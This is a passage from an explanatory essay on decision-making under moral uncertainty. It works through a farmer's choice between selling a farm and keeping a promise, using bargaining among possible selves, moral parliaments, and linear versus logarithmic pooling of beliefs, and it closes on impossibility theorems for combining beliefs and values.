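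As a remedy, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest looking for each self's worst outcome only among options that aren't Pareto dominated. The chance of selling is then 60 percent with or without d, the idle farm. But if Self 2 came to prefer d to c even slightly, c would no longer dominate d. Self 1's worst outcome would drop back to 0, and the chance of selling would fall to 20 percent.

If the selves fail to agree, the fallback could instead be to pick one at random and do what it wants. If Self 2 breaks its tie between c and d in Self 1's favor, this gives Self 1 an expected utility of 0.8 and Self 2 an expected utility of 0.4. Neither can then gain unless the other loses, so the result stays at a 60 percent chance of a and a 40 percent chance of c.

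If Self 2 would leave the farm idle, the selves expect only 0.6 and 0.4, and both can gain by agreeing. Under the best bargain, they sell the farm with a probability of 44 percent. Self 2 wins a concession just by being willing to waste income it doesn't care about. People sometimes bargain this way, but it is a poor reason for Mira to keep a promise.

Disagreement could also mean that whatever is already under way goes ahead. The possibilities give very different results:

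| If the selves disagree | Self 1 gets | Self 2 gets | Chance of selling after bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets its worst outcome | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Each gets its worst undominated outcome | 0.5 | 0 | 60% |
| Random self, ties broken in the other's favor | 0.8 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Random self, Self 2 leaves the farm idle | 0.6 | 0.4 | 44% |
| Mira keeps the farm and gives away its income | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
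| A sale she has already signed goes ahead | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Mira no longer needs k, but she needs a disagreement point, and choosing one implicitly sets k when lotteries are available. The best bargain then also maximizes a weighted sum in which k is Self 1's gain divided by Self 2's, and those gains depend on the disagreement point. In the first row the gains are 0.6 and 0.8, so k is 0.75, the value at which a and c tie.

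The choice of disagreement point matters less when there is a good compromise. If Mira can lease the farm to the clinic, which each self values at 0.95, she should do so under any of the first four disagreement points. In a similar example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, two theories each assign 1 to their own favorite option, 0 to the other's favorite, and 0.7 to a third option. With the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, the third option wins as long as each theory has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. But a weighted sum can also favor a good compromise. In Mira's case, it favors the lease for any k between about 0.08 and 13.5.

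### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a morally uncertain person imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Newberry and Ord develop the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). The delegates negotiate and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

Mira's parliament would have sixty delegates for Self 1 and forty for Self 2. Under majority rule, the sixty would win every vote and have no reason to negotiate. Newberry and Ord therefore tentatively favor *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 40 percent of the votes has a 40 percent chance of winning, so the minority has something to trade. Without a deal, Self 1 expects 0.8 from the vote and Self 2 expects 0.4, so all hundred delegates would prefer to vote for the lease.

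A real lottery could select an option that almost no delegate supports. To prevent this, Newberry and Ord have the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a similar step, in which a person does whatever the lottery makes most likely. They imagine someone who is 10 percent confident that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. A lottery would give this person a 10 percent chance of pushing him, which one of the three coauthors finds plausible and another finds wildly unattractive. With the extra step, the person would not push him.

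If Mira follows this alternative, her choice can depend entirely on the disagreement point. If it is the worst outcomes, c gets an 80 percent chance, so she keeps the farm. If it is random selection, a gets a 60 percent chance, so she sells it. The step also brings back majority rule whenever the selves can't find a compromise, because a self that had a 40 percent chance in the bargaining ends up with none.

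Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament can find compromises that a weighted sum misses. For example, a lease on worse terms might be worth 0.6 to Self 1 and 0.78 to Self 2. If disagreement gives each self 0, this lease has the largest product of the sure options, slightly ahead of c. But no value of k gives it the highest weighted sum, because it beats c only if k is below about 0.68 and beats a only if k is above about 0.77. This isn't clearly a fault in the weighted sum. Both selves would prefer a lottery with a 21 percent chance of a and a 79 percent chance of c, which is worth 0.605 to Self 1 and 0.79 to Self 2, so the lease makes sense as a compromise only if Mira won't gamble.

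### Dividing resources in proportion to probability

Some philosophers would give each view its own share of a person's resources. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes a banker who plans to donate most of her earnings and has 60 percent confidence in a view that favors global health charities and 40 percent in one that favors helping future generations. Lloyd thinks she should split the money 60 to 40. Maximizing a weighted sum rarely leads to this split. Suppose each view holds that a dollar does five times as much good in its favorite cause as in the other, and the two views share a scale. Giving h percent to health then has an expected value of 260 + 0.8h, which is highest when she gives everything to health.

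Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores internal bargaining that starts from such shares, and Kaczmarek and colleagues turn it into a "Moral Marketplace Theory". Each view's representative owns a share of the resources and can spend it freely or make deals with the others. Jane, for instance, is evenly split between a view that wants more births and a view that wants fewer. If each representative spends its half of her savings on its own cause, the effects cancel out. Both think malaria nets do some good, so they agree to spend all the savings on nets.

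The Nash product also gives the banker a 60–40 split if each view's utility is linear in its share and the disagreement point is each view's worst outcome, because 0.6 log x + 0.4 log(1 − x) is largest when x is 0.6. Scott Garrabrant calls maximizing averages of logarithms "geometric rationality". *The Least Controversial Application of Geometric Rationality* connects it with Nash bargaining and with Kelly betting, in which a gambler maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth. According to the post, its main virtues are that each possibility has influence in proportion to its weight and that nobody can change the result by dividing one possibility into several. The post is mainly about beliefs, and probabilities have a natural zero. Applying the method to values still requires a disagreement point, because utilities have no natural zero.

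Lloyd points out that the Nash product and the proportional split can differ when one view is risk-averse. Suppose the health view's utility is the square root of its share of the money, while the other view's utility is simply its share. The product then gives health about 43 percent if disagreement leads to the worst outcomes, and about 50 percent if it leads to random selection. Health gets less money because the view that favors it is risk-averse, which seems irrelevant to how much it should get. If the representatives own their shares, the split stays at 60 to 40.

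Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also note that when utilities are linear in money, the Nash product ranks splitting a donation exactly as high as tossing a weighted coin for the whole sum. They doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. If they are right, the product supports splitting but doesn't capture these people's reason for it.

Mira could sell sixty of the farm's hundred acres and give away both the proceeds and the income from the rest. Self 1 would value this at about 0.8, but Self 2 may see no value in it, because Mira promised to keep the farm and would be keeping only two fifths of it. Self 2 would rather have a 40 percent chance of keeping it all, and a lottery between a and c offers that without making Self 1 worse off. For indivisible choices like this, Kaczmarek and colleagues replace the shares with lottery tickets, so the disagreement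 point is random selection again.

### High stakes and separate decisions

Because k drops out, a self can't gain influence just by caring more about everything. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a donor who is almost certain that she should pay for malaria nets, but has a tiny degree of belief in a religion on which her donation would save a soul from hell. Under a weighted sum, the religion could determine her choice if saving a soul has a high enough value in it. Under the Nash product, multiplying the religion's values by any positive number doesn't change how her options are ranked.

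This protection isn't complete. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a very unlikely theory can still determine the choice if failing to agree would be much worse for the likely one. If Self 2 had a probability of only 1 percent, and disagreement gave Self 2 a utility of zero and Self 1 a utility of −49 or less, Mira should choose c with certainty.

A self can also use its influence where it cares most. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between two views. The utilitarian view slightly favors killing the one person and strongly favors reducing extinction risk. The common-sense view slightly favors giving to the homeless and strongly opposes killing.

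| Jenny's combined choice | Utilitarian view | Common-sense view |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the views bargain over both decisions together, each concedes the decision that matters less to it, and each gets a utility of 9. If they bargain over each decision separately, Jenny tosses a fair coin for each, and the expected utility is 0 on both views. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this dependence on how decisions are grouped the problem of small worlds. Only a single bargain covering her whole life would avoid dividing her decisions arbitrarily, and nobody could work out such a bargain.

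Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans the person can decide on now. Jenny can decide both matters at once, so she should let the two die and fund the extinction work. This seems right for Jenny, but it would make Mira's choice about the farm depend on how many other decisions she can plan at the same time.

In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to a weighted sum of suitably rescaled utilities, partly because of this problem. In the version they published in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they instead found bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

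### Splitting one self into two

Suppose Self 1 is really two selves, each with probability 0.3. If they value every option equally, the split makes no difference, because g₁^0.3 × g₁^0.3 equals g₁^0.6. Small differences between their values needn't matter either. Suppose one prefers to fight malaria and the other tuberculosis, and each values a gift to the other's cause at 98 percent of a gift to its own. If disagreement gives every self 0, Mira should divide any gift equally between the diseases, and the chance of selling remains 20 percent. By contrast, the same split reversed the verdict of My Favourite Theory.

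This stability depends on the exponents. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave them out, so probabilities matter only through the disagreement point. They consider the difference unimportant for their purposes, but it matters here. If disagreement means random selection and Self 2 would leave the farm idle, the unweighted product gives a 40 percent chance of selling, which rises to about 47 percent when Self 1 is counted as two selves. The weighted product gives 44 percent in both cases.

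### Bargaining before or after learning

The result can also depend on when the selves bargain. In Gustafsson's example against My Favourite Theory, a person chooses between a safe option and a risky one after a new argument has favored one of two theories. If selves representing the two theories bargain before the argument, they agree always to take the safe option, which is better on both theories. If they bargain after it, the person takes the risky option with 60 percent probability, whether the disagreement point is the worst outcomes or random selection. On both theories, this is no better than picking a theory at random.

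Mira could face a similar problem if there were an even chance of oil under the farm, which would make a sale a hundred times as valuable to Self 1. Self 2 would mind a sale equally with or without oil. Under random selection, Mira would have a 60 percent probability of selling whether or not there was oil. Both selves would do better by agreeing in advance that she will sell if there is oil and keep her promise if there isn't. Self 1 would be sure of the sale when it matters most, and the chance of keeping the promise would rise from 40 to 50 percent.

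Now suppose a survey finds no oil. The agreement requires Mira to keep the farm, but a new bargain would again give a 60 percent chance of selling. It is unclear whether an agreement her selves would have made, but never did, should bind her. Wei Dai has raised a version of this question, asking whether views that place value on how much life the universe could support should lose influence because the universe could have been far larger. In a 2019 comment on *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, Dai called it a central open problem for the moral parliament.

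With a fixed k, a weighted sum avoids the difficulty, because the plan that is best before the survey includes the choice that is best after it. Under the Nash product, Mira can have reason to discard the result of even a simple lottery. If she tosses a coin to choose between a and c, gets a, and applies the rule again before signing the sale, she should toss again.

### Whether possible selves can bargain

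Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the bargaining between theories "only metaphorical". When two people bargain, either can walk away, and there is usually a fact about what would happen next. Mira's possible selves can't walk away, so nothing would happen if they failed to agree. The Nash product is therefore at most a standard of fairness, not a prediction of their bargain's result, and the disagreement point has to represent what each self can fairly claim before any bargaining.

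Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would choose whichever disagreement point leads to the most satisfactory recommendations. Kaczmarek and colleagues want a more principled choice, so they base it on ownership. But Mira's selves own nothing, since the farm is hers, and she still needs a reason to treat them as owners.

If her 0.6 measures ignorance, such a reason is hard to find. As with fair lotteries, she owes nothing to a self that is only a mistaken guess about her values. If reflection is a chance process, random selection is a more natural starting point. Bargaining can then improve on the lottery when an option benefits both selves, as the lease does. If she can choose only between a and c, bargaining leaves her with the original lottery.

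## Combining the selves' beliefs by linear or logarithmic pooling

So far Mira's selves have disagreed about what matters but not about what will happen. They might also disagree about whether the charity will spend her money well, and then Harsanyi's theorem no longer applies. To calculate an expected value, Mira needs a single probability that the charity will spend it well. Linear and logarithmic pooling are two standard ways to combine the selves' probabilities into one.

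### Why the selves may disagree about facts

Two selves who start with the same probabilities and update on the same facts by Bayes' rule will end with the same probabilities. But different runs of reflection might turn up different facts. Even a self who knew every fact available today would have to guess what a charity will do next year, and two selves might weigh the same evidence differently.

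Philosophers dispute whether two people can both be reasonable when they weigh the same evidence differently. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) traces the dispute to Richard Feldman's uniqueness thesis, the claim that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude toward a proposition. If the thesis is true, at least one of two selves who disagree on the same evidence has made a mistake, and Mira should look for it before she averages their beliefs. Permissivists reject the thesis, so they can accept that both selves are reasonable.

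### Two ways of averaging

Suppose Self 1 is 90 percent confident that the charity will spend the money well, and Self 2 is 50 percent confident. We weight the selves equally for now to keep the arithmetic simple.

*Linear pooling* takes a weighted arithmetic average. If P₁ and P₂ are the selves' probabilities and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, the pooled probability of a claim X is

P(X) = w₁P₁(X) + w₂P₂(X).

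For the charity, this gives 0.70.

*Logarithmic pooling*, also called geometric pooling, starts from a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. It takes a weighted geometric average of the selves' probabilities for each possibility, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

P(s) = P₁(s)^w₁ × P₂(s)^w₂ / Σₜ P₁(t)^w₁ × P₂(t)^w₂.

The geometric averages are 0.671 for spending the money well and 0.224 for wasting it, so the pooled probability of spending it well is 0.671/0.895, or 0.75. With only two possibilities, odds are easier to use. Self 1's odds are 9 to 1 and Self 2's are 1 to 1, and the geometric average of 9 and 1 is 3, so the pooled odds are 3 to 1.

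With Mira's actual weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the two rules give 0.74 and 0.79.

### Learning before or after pooling

Suppose an auditor criticizes the charity, and such criticism is nine times as likely if the charity wastes money as if it doesn't. Each self divides its odds by nine, so Self 1's probability falls to 0.5 and Self 2's to 0.1. Mira could pool these new probabilities, or she could update the pool she already had.

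| | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Pool before the report | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Selves update, then Mira pools | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Mira pools, then updates the pool | 0.206 | 0.25 |

The logarithmic rule gives the same answer in either order because dividing both selves' odds by nine also divides their geometric average by nine. Statisticians call such a rule *externally Bayesian*, or say that it commutes with learning.

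Linear pooling with fixed weights usually doesn't. If E is the evidence, updating the pool gives a probability for X that differs from the pool of the updated selves by

w₁w₂ × (P₁(E) − P₂(E)) × (P₁(X|E) − P₂(X|E)) / P(E),

where P(X|E) is the probability of X given E. The difference is zero only if one self has all the weight, the selves found the evidence equally likely, or they agree about X once they have it. Elkin and Pettigrew credit this result to Madansky (1964). Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus in Motion*, use the case of equally likely evidence to rescue linear pooling. They prove that it commutes with learning as long as new information concerns only claims to which everyone already gives the same probability. Mira's selves don't meet this condition, since Self 2 thought a critical report almost three times as likely as Self 1 did.

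Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, show how the mismatch can cost money. Half of a company's board gives an anvil factory a two-thirds chance of success and a balloon factory a one-third chance, and the other half reverses these numbers. A broker charges $20,000 for a bet that pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every board member gives this a probability of 5/9, so the board accepts. Once the fate of the anvil factory is known, the broker charges $18,000 for a second bet, which pays $37,000 if the first one loses. The board's average probability that the first bet loses is one half, so it accepts again. It has paid $38,000 in total and will get back $37,000 whichever bet wins.

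Logarithmic pooling gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of one quarter. The first bet is then worth only $18,500, so the board avoids the loss, but only by turning down a bet that every member wanted to take. Russell and colleagues suggest that their results also bear on a single person who is "double-minded", which describes Mira quite well.

### Updating the weights as well

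Linear pooling also avoids the loss if each self's weight is multiplied by the probability that self gave the evidence, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. According to a theorem that Elkin and Pettigrew take from Howard Raiffa, pooling the selves' updated beliefs with these new weights gives the same result as updating the original pool.

In Mira's case, Self 1 gave a critical report a probability proportional to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, and Self 2 gave it one proportional to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5. Their weights therefore change from one half each to 0.265 and 0.735. Pooling the updated selves gives 0.265 × 0.5 + 0.735 × 0.1 = 0.206, and updating the earlier pool gives the same result. On the company's board, the half that was right about the anvil factory would have two thirds of the weight by the time of the second bet. The bet would then be worth about $16,400, so the board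 would refuse to pay $18,000 for it.

Elkin and Pettigrew think such a change of weights can be natural. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert about a racehorse. Daniel thinks the horse very likely won yesterday, and Fang thinks this very unlikely. When a newspaper reports that the horse did win, Daniel has the better record and so deserves more weight.

This reasoning treats a weight as the chance that a person's probabilities are the ones to trust. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, likewise find that averaging is correct when the uncertainty is about which of several cases, experts or models applies. But Mira's weights are the chances that she would become each self. The auditor's report should change them only if the probability of getting that report depends on which self she would become.

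A critical report might be evidence about which self she would become. If her reflection would include a careful study of the charity's accounts, she would be more likely to end up doubting a wasteful charity than an efficient one, so a critical report is evidence that she would become Self 2. But if the outcome depends only on which teacher she happens to meet first, the report is no evidence about which self she would become, and the weights should stay the same. In that case, it is also hard to see why she should average the selves' beliefs at all, because the fact that she would become 90 percent confident in the charity by accident is no evidence that the charity is any good.

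The change matters even more if Mira uses the same weights for the selves' values. The report would change those weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to about 0.35 and 0.65. The value of k at which a and c tie would then fall from 0.75 to 0.27, even before she considered what the report implies about the good her money would do. Changing the value weights is correct if the report is evidence about who she would become. If Self 2 has only shown that it is better at predicting audits, it should gain influence over her beliefs about charities but not over how much she values a promise.

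### Vetoes and the division of possibilities

Under logarithmic pooling, a self can veto a possibility by giving it a probability of zero. If Self 2 were certain that the charity would waste the money, the pooled probability that the charity would spend it well would be zero, even if Self 2 had a weight of only 1 percent. A probability close to zero has a similar effect. If Self 2 gave the charity a one-in-a-million chance of spending the money well and the selves had equal weights, the logarithmic pool would be about 0.3 percent and the linear pool 45 percent.

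*Information from coincidences* (2026) describes the logarithmic pool as the distribution with the smallest weighted average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the selves' individual distributions. Each self has a veto because this divergence is infinite if the pool gives any probability to a possibility that the self has ruled out. Minimizing the divergence in the opposite direction gives the linear pool, which has no veto.

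The logarithmic rule also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose the charity's new clinic will stay open, close for lack of staff or close for lack of money. Self 1 gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and Self 2 gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool is about 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13. If Mira combines the two kinds of closure into one outcome, the selves still give staying open 0.8 and 0.2, but its probability in the logarithmic pool falls to 0.50. In the linear pool, it is 0.50 either way.

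Splitting a possibility lowers its pooled probability if the selves disagree about the relative likelihood of its parts, and otherwise changes nothing. Mira would become more confident that the clinic will stay open just because her selves disagree about why it might close. The pooled probability of closure for lack of money is also 0.13, although both selves gave it 0.1.

Russell and colleagues apply the rule to the most detailed possibilities under consideration, because a coarser division loses information that may matter for later bets. This is good advice when everyone has agreed on a list of what might happen, but Mira can usually add more detail, so she would need to know how much to include.

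Elkin and Pettigrew also argue for linear pooling on grounds of accuracy. If a pool is not a weighted average of the individual probabilities, there is an alternative that everyone expects to be more accurate. For example, if we measure inaccuracy by squared error, both of Mira's selves would expect probabilities of 0.538, 0.362 and 0.1 to be more accurate than the logarithmic pool. These are a weighted average with a weight of about 0.56 on Self 1. Elkin and Pettigrew think the argument matters when all the members of a group have to endorse its opinion. It matters less when one person is revising their own beliefs after hearing others, which seems closer to Mira's situation.

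### What the theorems permit

Each rule follows from a short list of conditions. Around 1980, Kevin McConway, and independently János Aczél and Carl Wagner, showed that with at least three possibilities, linear pooling is the only rule that meets two conditions. The pooled probability of a claim must depend only on the selves' probabilities for that claim, and if all the selves give a claim the same probability, the pool must give it that probability too.

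Christian Genest gave a corresponding result for logarithmic pooling in 1984. According to Russell and colleagues, it shows that a rule must be logarithmic if it is externally Bayesian and the pooled probability of each possibility depends, before the final rescaling, only on the selves' probabilities for that possibility. Their own version requires only that the rule give the same result whether the selves learn that a claim is true before or after pooling, that the pooled beliefs change continuously with the selves' beliefs, and that the rule treat all possibilities alike. *A Theory Of Bayesian Groups* (Dietrich 2016) adds the requirement that no self rules out some particular possibility. If two selves each rule out everything the other thinks possible, the logarithmic rule gives no answer. Dietrich proves that a rule meeting conditions like these could cover such cases only by following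 one self alone.

Russell and colleagues prove that Mira cannot have the pooling rule she would most like, one that commutes with learning, treats the selves alike, treats the possibilities alike and keeps every probability on which the selves agree. Suppose one self gives three possibilities probabilities of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7, and another gives them 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. They agree on the third, so the pool must give it 2/7, and by symmetry the other two must get 5/14 each. Now both selves learn that the first possibility is false. One self's probabilities for the remaining two become 2/3 and 1/3, and the other's become 1/3 and 2/3, so by symmetry the pool must give each 1/2. But updating the old pool gives 5/9 and 4/9.

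Mira can treat her selves differently, since one is likelier than the other, but this doesn't help much. If her rule is continuous and meets the other conditions, it must be logarithmic, and unless it ignores one self, it will sometimes override a belief they share. She can escape this conflict by using a linear pool and updating its weights according to how well each self predicted earlier evidence. The theorems don't rule this out, because they assume that the pool depends only on the selves' current beliefs.

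Instead of settling on a single number, Mira could keep the whole range between the selves' probabilities, an option Elkin and Pettigrew discuss. The range would run from 0.5 to 0.9 before the report and from 0.1 to 0.5 after it. She gets the same range whether she combines the selves' probabilities before or after learning new evidence, and any probability on which the selves agree is kept. But an extreme self widens the range by the same amount whether that self's own chance is 60 percent or 1 percent, and a wide range may leave Mira unable to choose.

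### Selves with different evidence

A veto can be what Mira needs if the selves have learned different facts. Suppose the charity will open its next clinic in one of four districts, all equally likely at first. One run of reflection would find a document ruling out the fourth district, and another would find one ruling out the second and third. If both documents are reliable, the clinic must be in the first district. The logarithmic pool gives that district a probability of 1, while an equally weighted linear pool gives it only 5/12.

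Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume that everyone starts with the same probabilities, learns only truths, and reveals all their new probabilities. Logarithmic pooling then gives the same result as updating the original probabilities on everything anyone has learned. Linear pooling does this only if everyone has learned the same thing. The logarithmic result holds for any positive weights that add up to 1, so it doesn't matter how likely Mira is to become each self. A fact is evidence for her even if she would find it only on an unlikely run of reflection.

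In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2023) argue that this is weaker support than it seems. Other rules, such as one based on harmonic averages, also pass the test. If Mira knows a self's probabilities in that much detail, she can already see which possibilities its evidence rules out and could update on that evidence directly. If the selves started with different probabilities, the rule also combines those, which she may not want.

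Pettigrew and Weisberg also consider people who report their probabilities for hypotheses about chance, such as how often a coin lands heads. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and each watch a different 100 tosses. One sees 70 heads and the other sees 30. The logarithmic pool is what either would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, although together they have seen 100 heads in 200. The pool therefore reflects the right proportion of heads but only half the evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg call the overall case for the rule a "mixed bag".

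Raising each probability to the power of 1 instead of one half recovers the lost evidence, but it counts some evidence twice if the two people share evidence from the start or pool again later. For the charity, this rule multiplies the selves' odds, which gives 9 to 1 before the auditor's report and 1 to 9 after both selves have read it, when the report should have lowered the odds only to 1 to 1. If only Self 1 had read it, multiplying would correctly give 1 to 1. The ordinary logarithmic rule would also give 1 to 1, but its odds should have fallen to 1 to 3.

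Dietrich proves that no rule correctly handles both evidence that all the selves share and evidence that only one self has, when the evidence isn't itself one of the claims the selves have probabilities for. The exponents must add up to 1 for shared evidence, but each must be 1 for evidence that only one self has. Mira's selves both developed from her, so they probably share most of their evidence, and exponents that add up to 1 seem safer.

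When someone consults several possible selves in turn, multiplying the odds keeps the order from affecting the result. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) consider a person who pools beliefs about one question with each adviser and then adjusts their other beliefs to match. The order can matter under linear or logarithmic pooling, and multiplying the odds is the only standard rule that prevents this. So if Mira wants the order not to matter, she can't use exponents that add up to 1.

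### Pooling choices

The same formulas can combine the selves' choices. Suppose each self usually picks the option it thinks best, and makes large mistakes less often than small ones. In a common model, the probability that a self chooses option x is proportional to exp(βu(x)), where u(x) is the self's utility for x and β measures how reliably it picks the better option.

Linear pooling then amounts to selecting a self at random, according to the weights, and letting it choose. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the exponentials, which adds their exponents, so the probability of x is proportional to

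exp(β(w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x))).

This is how someone would choose if their utility were the weighted sum and they made the same kind of mistakes. The most likely choice is therefore always the option with the highest weighted sum. With β at 10, k at 1 and Mira's weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the probabilities are as follows:

| Option | Self 1 | Self 2 | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
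| a: sell, give everything | 98.7% | 0.0% | 59.2% | 25.6% |
| b: sell, give half | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| c: keep, give away the income | 0.7% | 50.0% | 20.4% | 69.6% |
| d: keep idle | 0.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 3.5% |

The linear pool leaves the farm idle one time in five, although c is better for Self 1 than leaving it idle and just as good for Self 2. Suppose Mira can also lease the farm to the clinic, and each self values the lease at 0.95. The linear pool then picks the lease about 32 percent of the time, and the logarithmic pool picks it about 89 percent of the time.

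Mira can't learn k from the selves' choices alone. If Self 2's β doubled while Self 1's stayed the same, the logarithmic pool would change exactly as if k had doubled, but Self 2 might choose more reliably because it is more careful, not because the promise matters more to it. Using choice probabilities to set k therefore assumes that all the selves are equally prone to error when the stakes are equal, and we can't check that without already being able to compare the stakes.

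Logarithmic pooling also lets a self veto an option it would never choose. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which combines agents' probabilities for outcomes, lists it as a disadvantage of linear pooling that no agent can block an outcome it considers undesirable. If Mira's Self 2 forbids selling, its veto would be as drastic as treating a sale as infinitely bad.

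If neither self ever made a mistake, Self 1 would always choose a, and Self 2 would always choose c or d. Each would give zero probability to everything the other might choose, so the logarithmic pool would give no answer. But if both selves make mistakes, and the probability of a mistake falls toward zero at the same rate for each, the logarithmic pool converges on c when k is 1, while the linear pool still gives selling the farm a probability of 0.6.

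## Combining beliefs and utilities at once

Mira can pool her selves' beliefs, add up their utilities, and use the results to calculate each option's expected value. But both selves may prefer the same other option to the one with the highest expected value.

Suppose a medical charity produces a will in which Mira's late father leaves the farm to the charity. Mira can settle or let a court decide whether the will is valid. Self 1 wants the charity to have the farm and is 90 percent confident that the will is valid. Self 2 wants the family to keep the farm and thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the will is valid. In the table, k is 1 and the selves have equal weight for now.

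| | Chance that the will is valid | Charity gets the farm | Family keeps the farm | Going to court | Settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Self 2 | 0.1 | −1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Each self expects to win, so both prefer going to court. But if Mira averages their beliefs and utilities, either verdict is worth nothing, so she should settle. She should also settle if she weights the selves at 0.6 and 0.4, because going to court is then worth about 0.03 with linear pooling and 0.04 with logarithmic pooling.

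### Two impossibility theorems

A cleverer rule wouldn't remove this kind of conflict. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) studied rules that derive a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs, and its values only from their values. The group also had to adopt any belief that all its members shared, and never choose an option if all of them preferred another. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that such a group must always take its beliefs from a single member, a dictator.

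Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result without requiring the group to treat beliefs and values separately. Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state it for two people. The two people and the group all have preferences that obey Savage's axioms, so each acts on a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome, and an outcome's utility doesn't depend on which events occur. The group also satisfies the Pareto condition, and the two people rank at least one pair of options the same way. The two people's probabilities must then be identical, unless their utilities differ at most in the choice of zero and unit.

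Mira's original options show why. Only Self 1 cares about a, selling the farm and giving everything away, and only Self 2 cares about d, keeping it idle. Both give a utility of 0 to z, in which a swindler takes the money. Savage's axioms cover every bet, however odd, including one that gives Mira a if the will is valid and z otherwise.

Self 1 finds this bet exactly as good as a lottery with an agreed 90 percent chance of a. Self 2 is indifferent too, because it doesn't care about a or z. By the Pareto condition, the aggregate must also be indifferent, so it must give the will a 90 percent chance of being valid. If d replaces a, only Self 2 cares about the bet, and it finds the bet exactly as good as a lottery with an agreed 10 percent chance of d. By the same reasoning, the aggregate must then give the will a 10 percent chance of being valid, which contradicts the first result.

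The aggregate could avoid the contradiction by not caring about a or not caring about d, but it would then ignore one self's values. This is why Mongin found only dictatorial rules under weak versions of the Pareto condition and no rule under the strong version. The strong version requires the aggregate to prefer a to z because Self 1 does and Self 2 is indifferent between them.

There are exceptions. If the selves all have the same beliefs, Mira can add their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and if they all have the same utilities, she can pool their beliefs linearly. Mongin also found that other solutions may exist when some people's beliefs or utilities are mixtures of other people's.

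For example, suppose Mira's beliefs and values would develop independently. She would then have four possible selves, one for each combination of a belief about the will and a view about the farm, and the probability of each combination would be the product of the two separate probabilities. The weighted average of the selves' expected utilities would equal the expected value she gets by pooling beliefs linearly and adding utilities, so she would prefer any option that all four selves preferred. They don't all prefer going to court, because a self who wants the charity to have the farm but doubts the will expects −0.8 from it. The original conflict arises because each set of values comes with only one of the beliefs.

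### The price of keeping every unanimous preference

Mira could keep the Pareto condition by giving up expected utility theory, but she would also have to give up *statewise dominance*, the much weaker requirement to prefer an option if its outcome is better whatever happens. Mongin and Pivato explain that the impossibility remains even under this requirement. With equal weights, settling is better than either verdict, so statewise dominance alone rules out going to court.

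Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Collective decisions under uncertainty*, keep the Pareto condition but don't require the group to follow expected utility theory. To score an option, their rule rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and calculates each person's expected utility using that person's own beliefs. It takes a weighted sum of these expected utilities for every set of weights in some range, and the lowest sum is the option's score. This favors options that don't give anyone a much lower expected utility than the others.

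Suppose Mira lets Self 1's weight range from 0.4 to 0.6. After rescaling, going to court is worth 0.9 to each self and settling is worth 0.55, so she prefers going to court. But if she knew the will was valid, letting the charity have the farm would score only 0.4, and if she knew it was invalid, letting the family keep the farm would also score 0.4. She would therefore prefer settling if she knew the verdict, whatever it was.

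If the offer stays open after the verdict but on slightly worse terms, so that each self values it at 0.05 instead of 0.1, Mira will accept it whoever wins. She will then have a settlement that both selves think is worse than the one she refused. If she foresees this, she will settle at once, unless she can bind herself to accept the verdict. A society might accept such a loss because it owes its members respect for their choices, but Mira needs a reason to accept it for the sake of selves who may never exist.

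### Agreement for opposite reasons

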